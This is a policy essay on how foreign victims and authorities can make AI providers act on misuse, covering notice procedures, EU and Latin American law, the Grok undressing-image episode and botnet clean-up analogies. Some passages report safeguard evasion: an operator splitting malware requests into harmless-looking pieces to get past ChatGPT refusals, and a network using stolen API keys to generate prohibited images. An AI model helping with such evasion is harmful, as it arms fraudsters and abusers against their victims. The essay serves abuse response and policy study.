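Some governments and companies have begun to address the gap. On 9 November 2026, a group of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The text, published in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has one clause on foreign harm, in which policymakers recognise that legal frameworks should clarify who is responsible for "large-scale damages", including where harm crosses borders. The signatories also see value in sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A fraud against a few hundred bank customers would probably not count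 as large-scale damage or a serious cyber incident, and the declaration has no provision on notices from victims.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch page, published a day later, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, presumably because the declaration remained open for signature. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration cannot be enforced. That complaint is fair from the point of view of a victim abroad, because the signatories include two of the providers most likely to receive a notice, but nothing in the text would let anyone require them to reply.

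*Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime* (Peralta, Velasco and Cassuto, 2025) is a much more detailed proposal from EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU-funded programme on justice and security in Latin America and the Caribbean. Countries in the region can adopt, change or ignore its 31 articles. Under Article 16, a country could apply its criminal law whenever the victim is a national or habitually lives there. Article 17 gives jurisdiction to the courts of the victim's home, the place where the harm occurred, or the place where the AI system is stored, among others. It also treats a perpetrator as domiciled wherever it has an authorised representative for its business. Under the DSA, by contrast, appointing a representative does not count as establishment in the EU. The difference matters mainly to sellers of purpose-built criminal tools, because an ordinary provider whose customer commits fraud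 is not a perpetrator under the model law.

The draft would still impose duties on an ordinary provider. Article 23 lets judicial authorities order any service provider that offers its services in their territory to hand over subscriber information. A provider that refuses must give its reasons, within a suggested 48 hours, and a court may fine it if those reasons are not good enough. Article 30 requires AI providers, deployers, distributors and almost anyone else involved in running a system to cooperate immediately and in good faith when somebody has used it to commit a crime. They too can be fined if they don't comply. The draft does not explain how a court in Honduras, for example, would collect a fine from a company with no property there.

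Article 20 protects providers from liability as long as they do not know of the crime, or act promptly once they do. A message from the police or another authority is enough to establish that knowledge, without a court order. It is unclear whether a bank's message would also be enough, because the draft allows for "other means of effective knowledge" without defining them. To keep its protection, the provider must remove the data or the AI system, or block access to it. Peralta and colleagues evidently borrowed this rule from those for web hosts, and it suits model providers poorly, since no sensible court would want a provider to remove the whole model.

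### How governments reached Grok

Around the start of 2026, many governments simultaneously tried to make one foreign AI company change its model. Users of the social network X had found that Grok, its built-in model, would edit photographs of real people to remove their clothes. Dataconomy cites separate analyses by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more in late December and January. Some pictures showed children. X and xAI, which built Grok and owned X at the time, were both American companies, while most of the governments that objected were outside the United States.

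The dates below come mainly from Ofcom (2026), Berry's *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (2026), RSIS (2026), Dataconomy, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom asks X for an explanation |
| 10 January | Indonesia temporarily blocks Grok |
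| 11 January | Malaysia follows |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| 14 January | X announces new restrictions |
| 15 January | The Philippines announces a ban |
| 23 January | Malaysia and the Philippines lift their bans |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 1 February | Indonesia restores access after a written commitment from X |
| 14 October | Ofcom begins to decide whether X broke the law |
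| 3 December | The Commission has still not reached a decision |

Other authorities used the powers they already had. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists a police raid on X's Paris offices, India's demand for compliance reports and a five-day ultimatum from Brazil's chief prosecutor. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. In the United States, where the companies are based, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

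Blocking was the fastest of the strong measures. Indonesia imposed a block about two weeks after the flood of images began, and Malaysia followed within a day. According to RSIS, the Malaysian authorities had already warned the company, whose safeguards relied largely on users reporting images after the fact.

X changed its service four days after the first block. By then half a dozen governments were putting pressure on it, so the timing does not show which of them caused the change. In a statement quoted by DW, X said it would stop the Grok account, for all users, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It would also prevent users from generating such pictures from scratch, but only in "those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Some reports merged the two measures. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026)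 described the editing ban as local, and Just Security concluded that xAI would do only the minimum that each country required. If X's own wording is accurate, people in countries that had done nothing still benefited somewhat from pressure by other governments.

They may have gained little. The Washington Times (2026) found that users without a paid subscription could still edit images the following afternoon. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said the subject had not consented. Just Security had already pointed out a more basic flaw in the local part of the restriction, which is that an Indonesian filter does not protect a woman in Jakarta from an image made abroad.

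In the British case, Ofcom could investigate X because users shared the images there with one another, but it explained in February 2026 that it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images. A chatbot that answers one user at a time, doesn't search the web and cannot produce pornography falls outside the Online Safety Act. On that reading, Ofcom would have no power over an API provider whose model wrote fraudulent texts to British bank customers.

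European law was broader as written, but X had applied it narrowly. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, read X's three reports and found that none of them treated Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". A company that assesses itself can leave out a feature that later causes harm, and the regulator may discover the omission only after people have been hurt.

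Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours, and that governments sign agreements requiring each regulator to respond as far as its own law allows. This would have helped regulators who learned of the problem late. It would have helped less in the Grok case, which was public knowledge within days, because the regulators lacked powers more than information.

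### Whether foreign duties conflict

If every country can impose duties on every provider, a provider may face contradictory demands. One state may order it to hand over a user's conversations while another forbids it. The provider may then follow the strictest rule everywhere because that is simplest, so people in other countries live under a law they never voted for.

The strictest rule may also be repressive. In 2021 Russia required large foreign internet companies to open local offices. That September, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny after, according to press reports, officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. The EU's legal representative and Russia's local office both give the state someone within its reach. A government like Mali's, whose intelligence service had an AI-built system to watch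 the country's phones, could use a duty to cooperate with investigators to ask who had complained about the system.

Defenders of local duties reply that companies selling abroad have always had to accept them. Carmakers meet the safety standards of each country in which they sell, and foreign banks need local licences. A provider that finds a country's terms intolerable can stay out of that country, as Anthropic already stays out of some. In its response, X limited part of its restriction to places where the law required it, which suggests that companies do not automatically adopt the strictest rule everywhere.

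This reply works for duties towards customers in the market but is weaker for foreign harm. The Indonesian filter did not apply to users in other countries, so it could not protect Indonesians from them. In the bank case, C wants the provider in B to act against a ring in A, which is more than a condition on sales in C. The answer probably depends on what C demands. The provider can acknowledge the bank's notice, check its records and preserve what it finds without revealing anything to C's government or restricting lawful speech in A or B. Real conflicts begin when C demands the user's name and messages, which is why states have separate treaties on evidence.

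### Resistance from Washington

The American government has objected to much milder intrusions. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. In August the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, warned more than a dozen of them that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their data security to satisfy foreign rules such as the DSA and the Online Safety Act. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. In January 2026, the Lowy Institute notes, the American and British governments quarrelled over a possible British ban on Grok, which Indonesia and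 Malaysia had already banned.

A duty to answer notices would not require a provider to censor Americans or weaken anyone's security, so the commission's warning would not obviously apply. A large foreign fine for ignoring a notice might still provoke the same reaction. When the European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for breaching the DSA's transparency rules, in a case separate from Grok, the American government said it would join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. But X also proposed measures to correct the breaches, and the EU accepted them in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

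The Commission has gone more than ten months without deciding the Grok case. Vergnolle describes intense American pressure on European regulators to enforce the DSA less strictly, but the delay may have other causes. Ofcom opened its own case two weeks before the Commission and had only reached the decision stage by October. It had warned at the outset that such investigations typically take months.

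## What a notice should contain and how a provider should check it

The provider in B receives the bank's message but may have no legal duty to read it. If it takes the message seriously anyway, it has to pass it to someone who can act, establish who sent it, match it to an account, judge what the user has done and reply to the bank. A provider that confuses these tasks with one another can easily reject a true report because it doesn't know the sender, or believe a false one because it carries a police crest.

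### From the inbox to the answer

A model provider needs at least a published address that accepts messages from people who are not its customers. For *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites* (2013), Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon rented space from 22 web hosting companies, set up harmless imitations of hacked websites and complained about them by email. One large host ignored the first two of four complaints and answered the others with an automatic message that directed the sender to its website. The right form was hard to find there and required registering an account. A fraud victim who didn't read the host's language would probably have given up.

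How carefully a provider must check who sent a notice depends on what the sender asks for. If a bank asks the provider to investigate an account, the provider can test the bank's claim against its own records, so an anonymous tip with the same evidence would be just as useful. A request for the customer's name requires a closer check of the sender, because the provider's records cannot show whether the sender has a right to that information.

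Finding a matching account shows which account produced the text, but not whether its owner misused the model. The user may be a security firm that writes fake bank messages to train the bank's employees, or a thief may have used the owner's key. Staff therefore need to read the surrounding requests, if they still exist, as well as the one the notifier quoted.

The provider can reply to the bank briefly, with a case number when it receives the notice and later a sentence saying whether it found an account and acted. It need not name the customer. Even this short reply would go beyond Anthropic's published procedure.

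### What the provider needs from the notifier

Unlike a notice about a website, which can simply give the site's address, a notice about a model API has to help the provider find a few requests among millions. Some kinds of evidence are much more useful for this than others.

| What the notifier sends | How the provider can use it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Request number from a recovered log | Look up a single request | The number may be the reseller's own |
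| Part of an API key | Identify the account | The key may be stolen |
| The abuser's instructions to the model | Search stored requests for the wording | The customer may have zero data retention |
| Exact text of a message | Search stored answers | The abuser may have edited it; short messages resemble many others |
| Times, with the time zone | Narrow the search | The abuser may send a message days after the model wrote it |
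| Network addresses | Compare them with the addresses that called the API | The victim usually sees a different machine |

Recovered logs are the best evidence because many APIs attach a unique number to every answer, and a program that keeps logs may record it. Anyone who reads a complete API key in an email can use it, so the notifier should send only the first and last few characters and say where the key was found. The notifier should send text as text, in its original language, because a translation or a blurred screenshot is nearly useless for a search. The notifier should also say whether the abuse is continuing and whether police have asked for secrecy.

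Most victims have almost none of this information. A bank customer who lost her savings has only a text message, the number it came from and the time it arrived. Nothing in the message shows that a model wrote it, let alone whose model. The bank's team can offer more only because it found the ring's program, much as Gambit came across the attacker's conversations in the Mexican case.

A workable compromise would require the provider to acknowledge every notice and to search its records whenever a notice contains at least one item that staff can look up. Requiring a search for every message that alleges fraud would be unreasonable, but a rule that covered only well-documented notices would let the provider ignore most victims. If a notice contains nothing staff can look up, the provider should say what is missing. The victim can then go to her bank or the national cyber agency, which may be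 able to combine her message with evidence from a seized server.

### What experiments with notices have found

The best evidence on whether notices work comes from hacked websites, because researchers can see from outside whether a site is still harmful. *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) used reports that the anti-malware organisation StopBadware received over two months in 2011 about sites spreading malicious software. Within a day of a detailed notice, 32 per cent of the sites were clean, compared with 13 per cent of those that received no notice. After 16 days the figures were 62 and 45 per cent. Notices with only a minimal description did about as well as no notice, and a further notice from a second source did not help.

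In *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether the sender of an abuse report affects cleanup. In the winter of 2014–15 they randomly sampled sites that criminals had infected through the Asprox botnet, a network of hijacked machines. They sent 480 reports about 240 of the sites, one to each site's hosting company and one to its owner, and left a similar number of sites unreported for comparison. The reports were identical except for the sender and a link to advice. Each came from a Dutch university, StopBadware or an unknown individual with a Gmail address.

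In the first of two campaigns, 65 to 81 per cent of the reported sites were clean after 16 days, compared with 35 per cent of the sites that were not reported. In the second, 44 to 49 per cent of the reported sites were clean, compared with 26 per cent of the others. StopBadware's reports had the best results in the first campaign, but each sender reported only about 20 sites, so the difference could easily have been chance. In the second campaign, each sender reported about 60 sites, and the three senders' results were almost the same. Cetin and colleagues attribute the lower success of the second campaign to a change in the botnet that made infections harder to verify. They also found that 173 of the 240 messages to site owners bounced, but only one message to a hosting company did.

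*I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial run from Karlsruhe. Between April 2022 and November 2023, 581 owners of hacked German websites received notices from a university, a hosting company or the federal cyber agency's emergency response team. Another 205 sites served as a control group. Some notices warned that the host might block the site, others warned that its reputation would suffer, and the rest mentioned no consequences.

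After eight weeks and two notices, 42 per cent of the notified sites were clean. Among the sites the team could track reliably, the mean time to repair was 40 to 42 days with a notice and 52 days without one. Neither the sender nor the wording made a significant difference. The researchers telephoned owners who had done nothing and found that many had missed the email or taken it for spam. One doubted that a federal office would scan small websites for free.

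The largest study, *Remedying Web Hijacking* by Li, Ho and colleagues, analysed 760,935 hijackings that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Owners cleaned up more than 75 per cent of the sites when Google contacted them directly, 55 per cent when browsers and search results displayed warnings, and 43 per cent when only search results did. These results are the hardest to interpret because Google had no unwarned group for comparison, and its most direct messages went to owners who had registered for its Search Console service, who probably look after their sites better than most.

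### How well these findings fit AI providers

The site owners in these trials were mostly careless or overworked. They had to notice an email, believe it and repair a computer they may not have understood. A large AI provider has paid staff and can suspend an account within minutes, so the hosting companies that received half of Cetin and colleagues' reports are a closer comparison. The 42 per cent in the German trial should not be the standard for judging a provider.

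The finding about detail probably applies even more strongly to AI providers, because a host that receives a vague complaint can at least open the website, while an AI provider may have nothing to examine.

The finding that the sender matters little is less likely to apply here. Anybody can check a report of a hacked page by visiting the page, whoever sent the report. An AI provider often cannot check what happened outside its service, such as whether a message reached a victim or whether money disappeared, so it has to rely partly on the notifier. A second notice about the same ring is also worth reading, despite Vasek and Moore's result, because the first may contain the wording of a message and the second may contain part of a key.

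The biggest difference between hacked sites and misused AI accounts is in what happens after a notice is acted on. Owners of hacked sites wanted the attacker gone, yet Li and colleagues found that more than 12 per cent of sites were hacked again within 30 days. A fraud ring that has been banned wants to come back, so the share of notices that lead to a ban would overstate how much abuse the notices stop. Botnet clean-up offers better evidence on that point.

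### What a notice does under European law

The model law for Latin America leaves open whether a bank's message is enough to give a provider knowledge of a crime. EU law is clearer for web hosts. The DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), protects a host from liability for what its users store as long as the host does not know that the material is illegal. A host that learns this keeps the protection only if it acts expeditiously to remove the material or block access to it.

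A private person's notice can establish that knowledge. It has to be precise enough for a diligent host to recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Knowing in a general way that criminals use the service is not enough. Article 16 requires hosts to make it easy to submit notices with four elements:

- the reasons why the notifier considers the material illegal
- its exact electronic location, such as a web address, with further details where necessary
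- the notifier's name and email address, except in cases of child sexual abuse
- a statement that the notifier believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete

The bank's notice would meet most of these requirements, since instructions to imitate a bank and link to a false copy of its website need little legal analysis. The location requirement is harder to meet, because the provider has at most a log showing that its model wrote the messages. A drafter adapting Article 16 to AI should replace the web address with a request number, part of a key or some other item from the table above.

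Article 16 may not cover a model API, since it applies only to services that store users' information at their request. *Between Search and Platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) bases the case for treating ChatGPT as a host on the fact that it stores users' inputs and "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot that users configure. This reasoning is plausible for a chat service where people return to old conversations, but weaker for an API that keeps requests for 30 days to detect abuse, because the provider stores them for its own purposes. If the API also lets customers upload files for later use, that part of the service may well be hosting.

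Other lawyers doubt that the Act covers even ChatGPT. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2025), the law professor Joan Barata says that ChatGPT does not seem to fit any of the Act's three main categories, which include hosting. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) describes a structural gap in which the Commission may be able to act against a platform that contains a generative model but not against the model itself. Ershad Tavanadoost (2026) traces the difficulty to an older distinction in EU law between intermediaries and those who create content.

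The Commission has since settled part of the argument by designating ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT is the first chatbot with that status, and OpenAI was given four months to comply (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). This does not necessarily help the bank, because the duty to process notices falls on hosts and the Act leaves unclear whether a search engine is one. Lorente and Gardhouse had to argue the point. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* adds that businesses do not acquire the status merely by using ChatGPT or its API.

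Even if the API did count as hosting, the threat of losing immunity might have little force. Under the Act's preamble, immunity does not cover information that comes from the service provider itself, which arguably includes a model's answers. If so, the provider has no immunity for those answers to lose through a notice. A lack of immunity also does not make the provider liable, because the Act leaves liability to other EU or national law. A precise notice could still matter in an ordinary negligence claim, because the provider could no longer say that it had no reason to suspect the account.

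The DSA also creates *trusted flaggers*, organisations whose notices online platforms must handle first. They need expertise, independence from the platforms and a record of careful work, and they must publish a report on their notices each year. But a national regulator grants the status only to applicants established in its own EU country, so a Mexican security firm or C's cyber agency could not apply, however accurate its reports. A rule for foreign harm should admit notifiers from abroad based on their past notices.

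### Forged, malicious and political notices

A request sent from a genuine police email address may still be forged. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to people who had sent forged emergency requests, according to Bloomberg. In November 2024, the FBI warned American companies that criminals were sending such requests from hacked US and foreign government email accounts.

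A provider can guard against false requests by telephoning the police force on a number it has found independently. OpenAI receives only about one emergency request a week, so it can call each time. An unfamiliar force abroad takes longer to check, but the provider can preserve the data in the meantime, which does no harm if the request turns out to be false.

Competitors also send false complaints. Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter, who studied American copyright notices in 2006, found that businesses targeting apparent competitors had sent 57 per cent of the notices asking Google to remove search links. Model resellers are especially easy to frame, because a rival can buy access from one, request fraudulent messages through it and then report them. The provider's logs would match the notice. Before suspending a reseller, the provider should therefore ask it which of its customers sent the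 requests, unless the reseller appears to be part of the fraud.

Canali and colleagues tested how hosts handle false complaints by reporting clean websites. One host suspended a site the day it received the complaint, and another deleted all the pages. Only four of the 22 hosts replied that they had looked and found nothing wrong. Half of the hosts had never answered the genuine complaints, so their silence about the false ones may not reflect good judgement.

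Checking the sender's identity does not help when a government misuses the process, because the notice comes from a real police officer. The DSA offers a partial safeguard by defining illegal content through the law of the EU and its member states, so a post that is a crime only in Iran is not illegal content under the Act. A provider can similarly check whether the conduct breaks the provider's own rules or the law of the country where it operates.

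But governments can accuse dissidents of ordinary crimes. In 2013 Interpol, the international police organisation, refused to help Russia locate Bill Browder, an investor and prominent critic whom Russia wanted for fraud, because it judged the case predominantly political. Unlike Interpol, an AI provider may be able to see what the account has done. If the police allege fraud but the user has asked only for leaflets against the government, the provider can close the case.

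The provider must then be careful with its reply, because telling the police that it "found no violation" on a named journalist's account confirms that the journalist has an account. When a government's notice names a person, the safest reply is to acknowledge receipt and say that the provider does not discuss individual customers. Article 17 of the DSA requires hosts to give users reasons when they suspend an account, but to reveal the notifier's identity only where strictly necessary. This protects a fraud victim from the fraud ring they reported, but it could also prevent a dissident from learning that a government had complained. The provider could at least tell the user that the notice came from a public authority, unless that would endanger a genuine investigation.

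The Act also requires online platforms to warn anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices and, if this continues, to temporarily stop processing their notices. Platforms must consider the number, proportion and gravity of the unfounded notices and, if possible, the sender's intention. This rule could be too blunt for a national police force, because the force that complains about dissidents may also be the only one investigating a real fraud. Moving its notices to the back of the queue would be safer than ignoring them.

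### How errors accumulate

An example with invented figures shows why false notices matter even to competent reviewers. A provider receives 1,000 notices a day, each about a different account, and 100 of them are correct. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each notice recognises 80 per cent of the abusers but also flags 5 per cent of the honest customers. With 30 minutes, the reviewer recognises 90 per cent of the abusers and flags 1 per cent of the honest customers. The provider could also spend six minutes on every notice and then 30 more on each flagged account, which confirms 90 per cent of the flagged abusers and clears 80 per cent of the flagged honest customers.

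| Method | Hours of work a day | Abusers suspended | Abusers missed | Honest customers suspended | Share of suspensions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes for every notice | 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 36% |
| Thirty minutes for every notice | 500 | 90 | 10 | 9 | 9% |
| Six minutes, then 30 for flagged accounts | 162.5 | 72 | 28 | 9 | 11% |

The two-stage method prevents as many wrongful suspensions as the thorough one with about a third of the work, but it misses the most abusers. The results also depend heavily on who sends the notices. If many malicious notices reduce the share of correct ones from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the six-minute check suspends eight abusers and about 50 honest customers a day, even though the reviewers are just as accurate as before. If 60 per cent of the notices from a reliable group are correct, only 4 per cent of the resulting suspensions are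 wrong. This is a good reason to prioritise notifiers with an accurate record, even though a famous name made no difference in the website trials.

### Wrongful suspension, missed abuse and appeals

Whether a provider should accept more wrongful suspensions to stop more abuse depends on the account. Let *p* be the probability, after review, that an account is abusive, *H* the harm that suspending it would prevent if it is abusive, and *C* the harm that suspending it would do if the customer is honest. Suspension is the better choice on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*).

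For a new account with one user, a correct suspension might prevent four times as much harm as a mistaken one would cause, so a probability of abuse above 20 per cent would justify suspension. For a reseller with thousands of honest customers, a mistaken suspension might cause four times as much harm as a correct one would prevent, so the provider would need a probability above 80 per cent. In the invented example, an account flagged by the six-minute check has a 64 per cent probability of being abusive, which is enough to suspend the single user but not the reseller. After the second look the probability is 89 per cent, which is enough to suspend either.

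*H* includes only the harm that the suspension would prevent. If the ring can open a new account the next morning, *H* is one day's fraud, however much the ring steals in a year. A provider that cannot keep abusers out therefore has a weaker case for suspending doubtful accounts. It can also lower *C* by choosing a milder measure, such as revoking a single key or limiting the number of requests.

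Appeals can correct some mistakes. Anthropic reversed about a tenth of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026, but users appealed fewer than 4 per cent of all bans. Those who did not appeal presumably include many abusers who knew they would lose and some honest people who moved to a competitor, so the reversal rate does not measure how many bans were wrong.

When the owner of a hijacked website claimed to have cleaned it, Google could check by examining the pages again. Li and colleagues found that 80 per cent of owners had cleaned their sites by their first appeal. An AI provider reviewing an appeal has a harder task because it has no page to examine and has to reread the requests that led to the suspension. It therefore needs to keep those requests at least until the time for an appeal has passed.

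Under Article 20 of the DSA, online platforms must accept complaints for at least six months after a decision and have qualified staff supervise the outcome. An outside body can then review the dispute, normally within 90 days, but cannot impose a settlement. A small company that has built its product on a model may go out of business before the review ends, and reopening its account will not bring back customers who have left. An appeal also cannot retrieve personal data that the provider has given to someone impersonating a police officer.

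The same article lets notifiers complain when a platform rejects their notice. AI providers should do the same, because most appeal systems take appeals only from people who have lost an account, so they don't reveal when a notice was wrongly rejected. If the provider tells the bank that it found nothing, the bank's team may be able to send a request number or a longer extract from the program.

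## Cutting off the abuser: what botnet clean-up shows

Suppose the bank's notice leads the provider in B to the reseller's account and confirms the fraud. The provider can cut off the ring, but the ring will try to return. In other cases, the account may belong to an honest business. Internet companies have long faced both problems with *botnets*, which are groups of computers or other devices that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The infected devices contact the criminals' *control servers* for instructions, such as to send spam or flood a website with traffic.

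### How defenders dismantle a botnet

Defenders first have to find the infected machines. They can run decoy devices that record which machines attack them, or take over an internet address that the infected machines contact and point it at their own server. This server, called a *sinkhole*, sends no harmful commands and records every machine that connects. Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation, sends network operators daily lists of infected machines on their networks. The internet provider knows which customer uses each address, so it can warn the customer. If the customer does not act, it can filter the traffic that the infection uses or suspend the connection, as Jhaveri and colleagues describe. Police, or companies with a court order, seize the servers that control the infected machines.

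The fight against Conficker, a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows from November 2008, succeeded at only half of this. Each infected computer generated 250 domain names a day and tried to reach them, so the worm's author could send new instructions through any he registered. Security companies, researchers and the bodies that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the names first. The author then released a version that would generate 50,000 names a day starting in April 2009. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries.

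The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history based on interviews with 15 members, records that they saw keeping Conficker's author from controlling the botnet as their greatest success and leaving millions of computers infected as their greatest failure. The author's intentions remained unclear, so it is hard to say how much harm the blocking prevented.

### What quarantine achieved

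Internet providers can put more pressure on owners through a *walled garden*, a quarantine that cuts a customer off from most of the internet. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial at a European internet provider with several million customers. The trial covered customers whose devices were infected with Mirai, malware that attacks poorly secured equipment such as internet cameras. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 permitted domains, including sites for clean-up tools, webmail and online banking. If they tried to open any other page, they saw a notice explaining the infection and how to remove it.

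The researchers randomly assigned 123 customers to quarantine, an email or no message.

| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median duration of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No message | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Email made no measurable difference. The figure for customers who received no message is probably high because restarting a device removes Mirai, although the device remains vulnerable. The groups were small, but the difference between quarantine and no message was statistically significant. In an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, only 5 per cent showed signs of reinfection in the following five months.

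Customers could release themselves from quarantine by filling in a form listing the steps they had taken, unless they had been quarantined repeatedly within 30 days. Çetin (2020) found in *Increasing the Impact of Voluntary Action Against Cybercrime* that being able to leave so easily did not make people careless. In another of his studies, almost three quarters of quarantined users had cleaned their machines by the end of their second quarantine.

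However, the internet provider never quarantined business customers or customers of its cheaper brand. Çetin and colleagues doubt that quarantine will spread widely, because internet providers have little incentive to use it. An AI provider may be similarly reluctant to interrupt service to a reseller that pays it millions.

### What came back after Operation Endgame

Quarantine cleans infected machines but leaves the people who control them free to rebuild. In June 2026 police in Europe and North America, working with private companies, attacked three malware services as part of Operation Endgame, a series of international actions against cybercrime. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that 326 servers and 142 domains were disabled. One of the services, StealC, steals passwords and other data from infected computers. According to Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026),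 criminals rent it and manage the stolen data through a central website. They often installed it through Amadey, another of the three services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* cites Microsoft's finding that the two were linked to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May.

The defenders paid more attention to the victims than the Conficker group had. Police obtained almost 30 million passwords and other login details that StealC had stolen. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* says the organisation passed on parts of this data so that defenders could clean the affected computers. For SocGholish, the third service, Shadowserver sent details of about 1.4 million hacked websites to national response teams and network owners, according to its *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026).

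StealC was back within five months. In November police took down more than 100 of its servers and traced the rebuilt network to Virtualine, a *bulletproof host*, or one that knowingly serves criminals. *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026) reports that no arrests or charges accompanied the second action. The June total covers three services, so it is unclear whether StealC had returned at its former size. In the same week, police and their partners also cleaned 681 websites that had been spreading a different malware, Gootloader, according to the Dutch police in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026).

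### The same steps at a model provider

Most of these steps have an equivalent at a company that runs a model API.

| Botnet clean-up | Model API | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identify infected machines | Find the keys and accounts that send abusive requests | Most account holders chose to send their requests |
| Tell the internet provider | Send a notice to the model provider or reseller | The notifier rarely knows the account |
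| Warn or quarantine the customer | Warn the owner of a stolen key and restrict the key | A warning helps a criminal customer escape |
| Seize control servers | Close the ring's accounts and seize the relay that forwards its requests | The ring can keep using messages and programs it already has |
| Redirect machines to a sinkhole | Accept the ring's requests but return only refusals | The ring soon notices |

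The quarantine results therefore apply to owners of stolen keys and perhaps to careless resellers, who can fix the problem once they know about it. They are weak evidence of how a fraud ring reacts to a ban. StealC is better evidence, but it is only one case, and its operators ran a much larger business than most people banned from an AI service run.

### From a rate limit to action against a reseller

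A provider can take several measures against the ring, from imposing a *rate limit* (a cap on requests in a given time) to ending the reseller's contract.

| Action | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Slows mass messaging; does little damage if the suspicion is wrong | The ring spreads requests over several keys; one answer may be enough to finish a piece of malware |
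| Block one key | Stops the reported program; leaves the customer's other programs running | The ring switches to its next key |
| Suspend the account | Covers every key the account has | The ring opens another account; the account holder may be a victim |
| Suspend linked accounts | Removes the ring's spare accounts | Honest people may share a network address with the ring |
| Act against the reseller | Can reach customers whom the provider cannot see | Honest customers lose access; the reseller may buy access under another name |

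Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit against alleged abusers, describes how the company handles abuse by customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it runs OpenAI's models. Software flags suspicious content and patterns of use, and staff may then review them. Once Microsoft confirms enough abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before a suspension. In severe or recurring cases, Microsoft can suspend access without first giving the customer that chance. This exception is needed because a fraud ring that received the email would use the extra days to move its work elsewhere.

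A rate limit is a suitable response to a ring that needs thousands of messages a day, but it would have done little in a case that OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes. A Russian-speaking operator used a small number of ChatGPT accounts to develop programs for stealing passwords. When the model refused openly malicious requests, he asked for harmless-looking pieces of code, which he probably assembled himself. OpenAI disabled all the accounts. It had seen the users post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals, which gave it stronger grounds for linking the accounts to criminals than a shared network address would.

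In the bank case, the provider could rate-limit the reseller's key and give the reseller a few hours to cut off the ring. If the reseller refuses or the messages continue, the provider can suspend the key. The provider could also immediately block requests containing the ring's instructions. This would spare the reseller's other customers, but the ring may evade the filter by rewording its instructions.

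### When the account holder is a victim

Programmers sometimes leave API keys in code that they publish, and thieves run software that searches public code for them.

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited images, and then that the keys were stolen. In December it sued ten unidentified people in an American court over a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them; and users, who made the images. Many of these were sexual images of celebrities. By February 2025 Microsoft had named four defendants, who it believes live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

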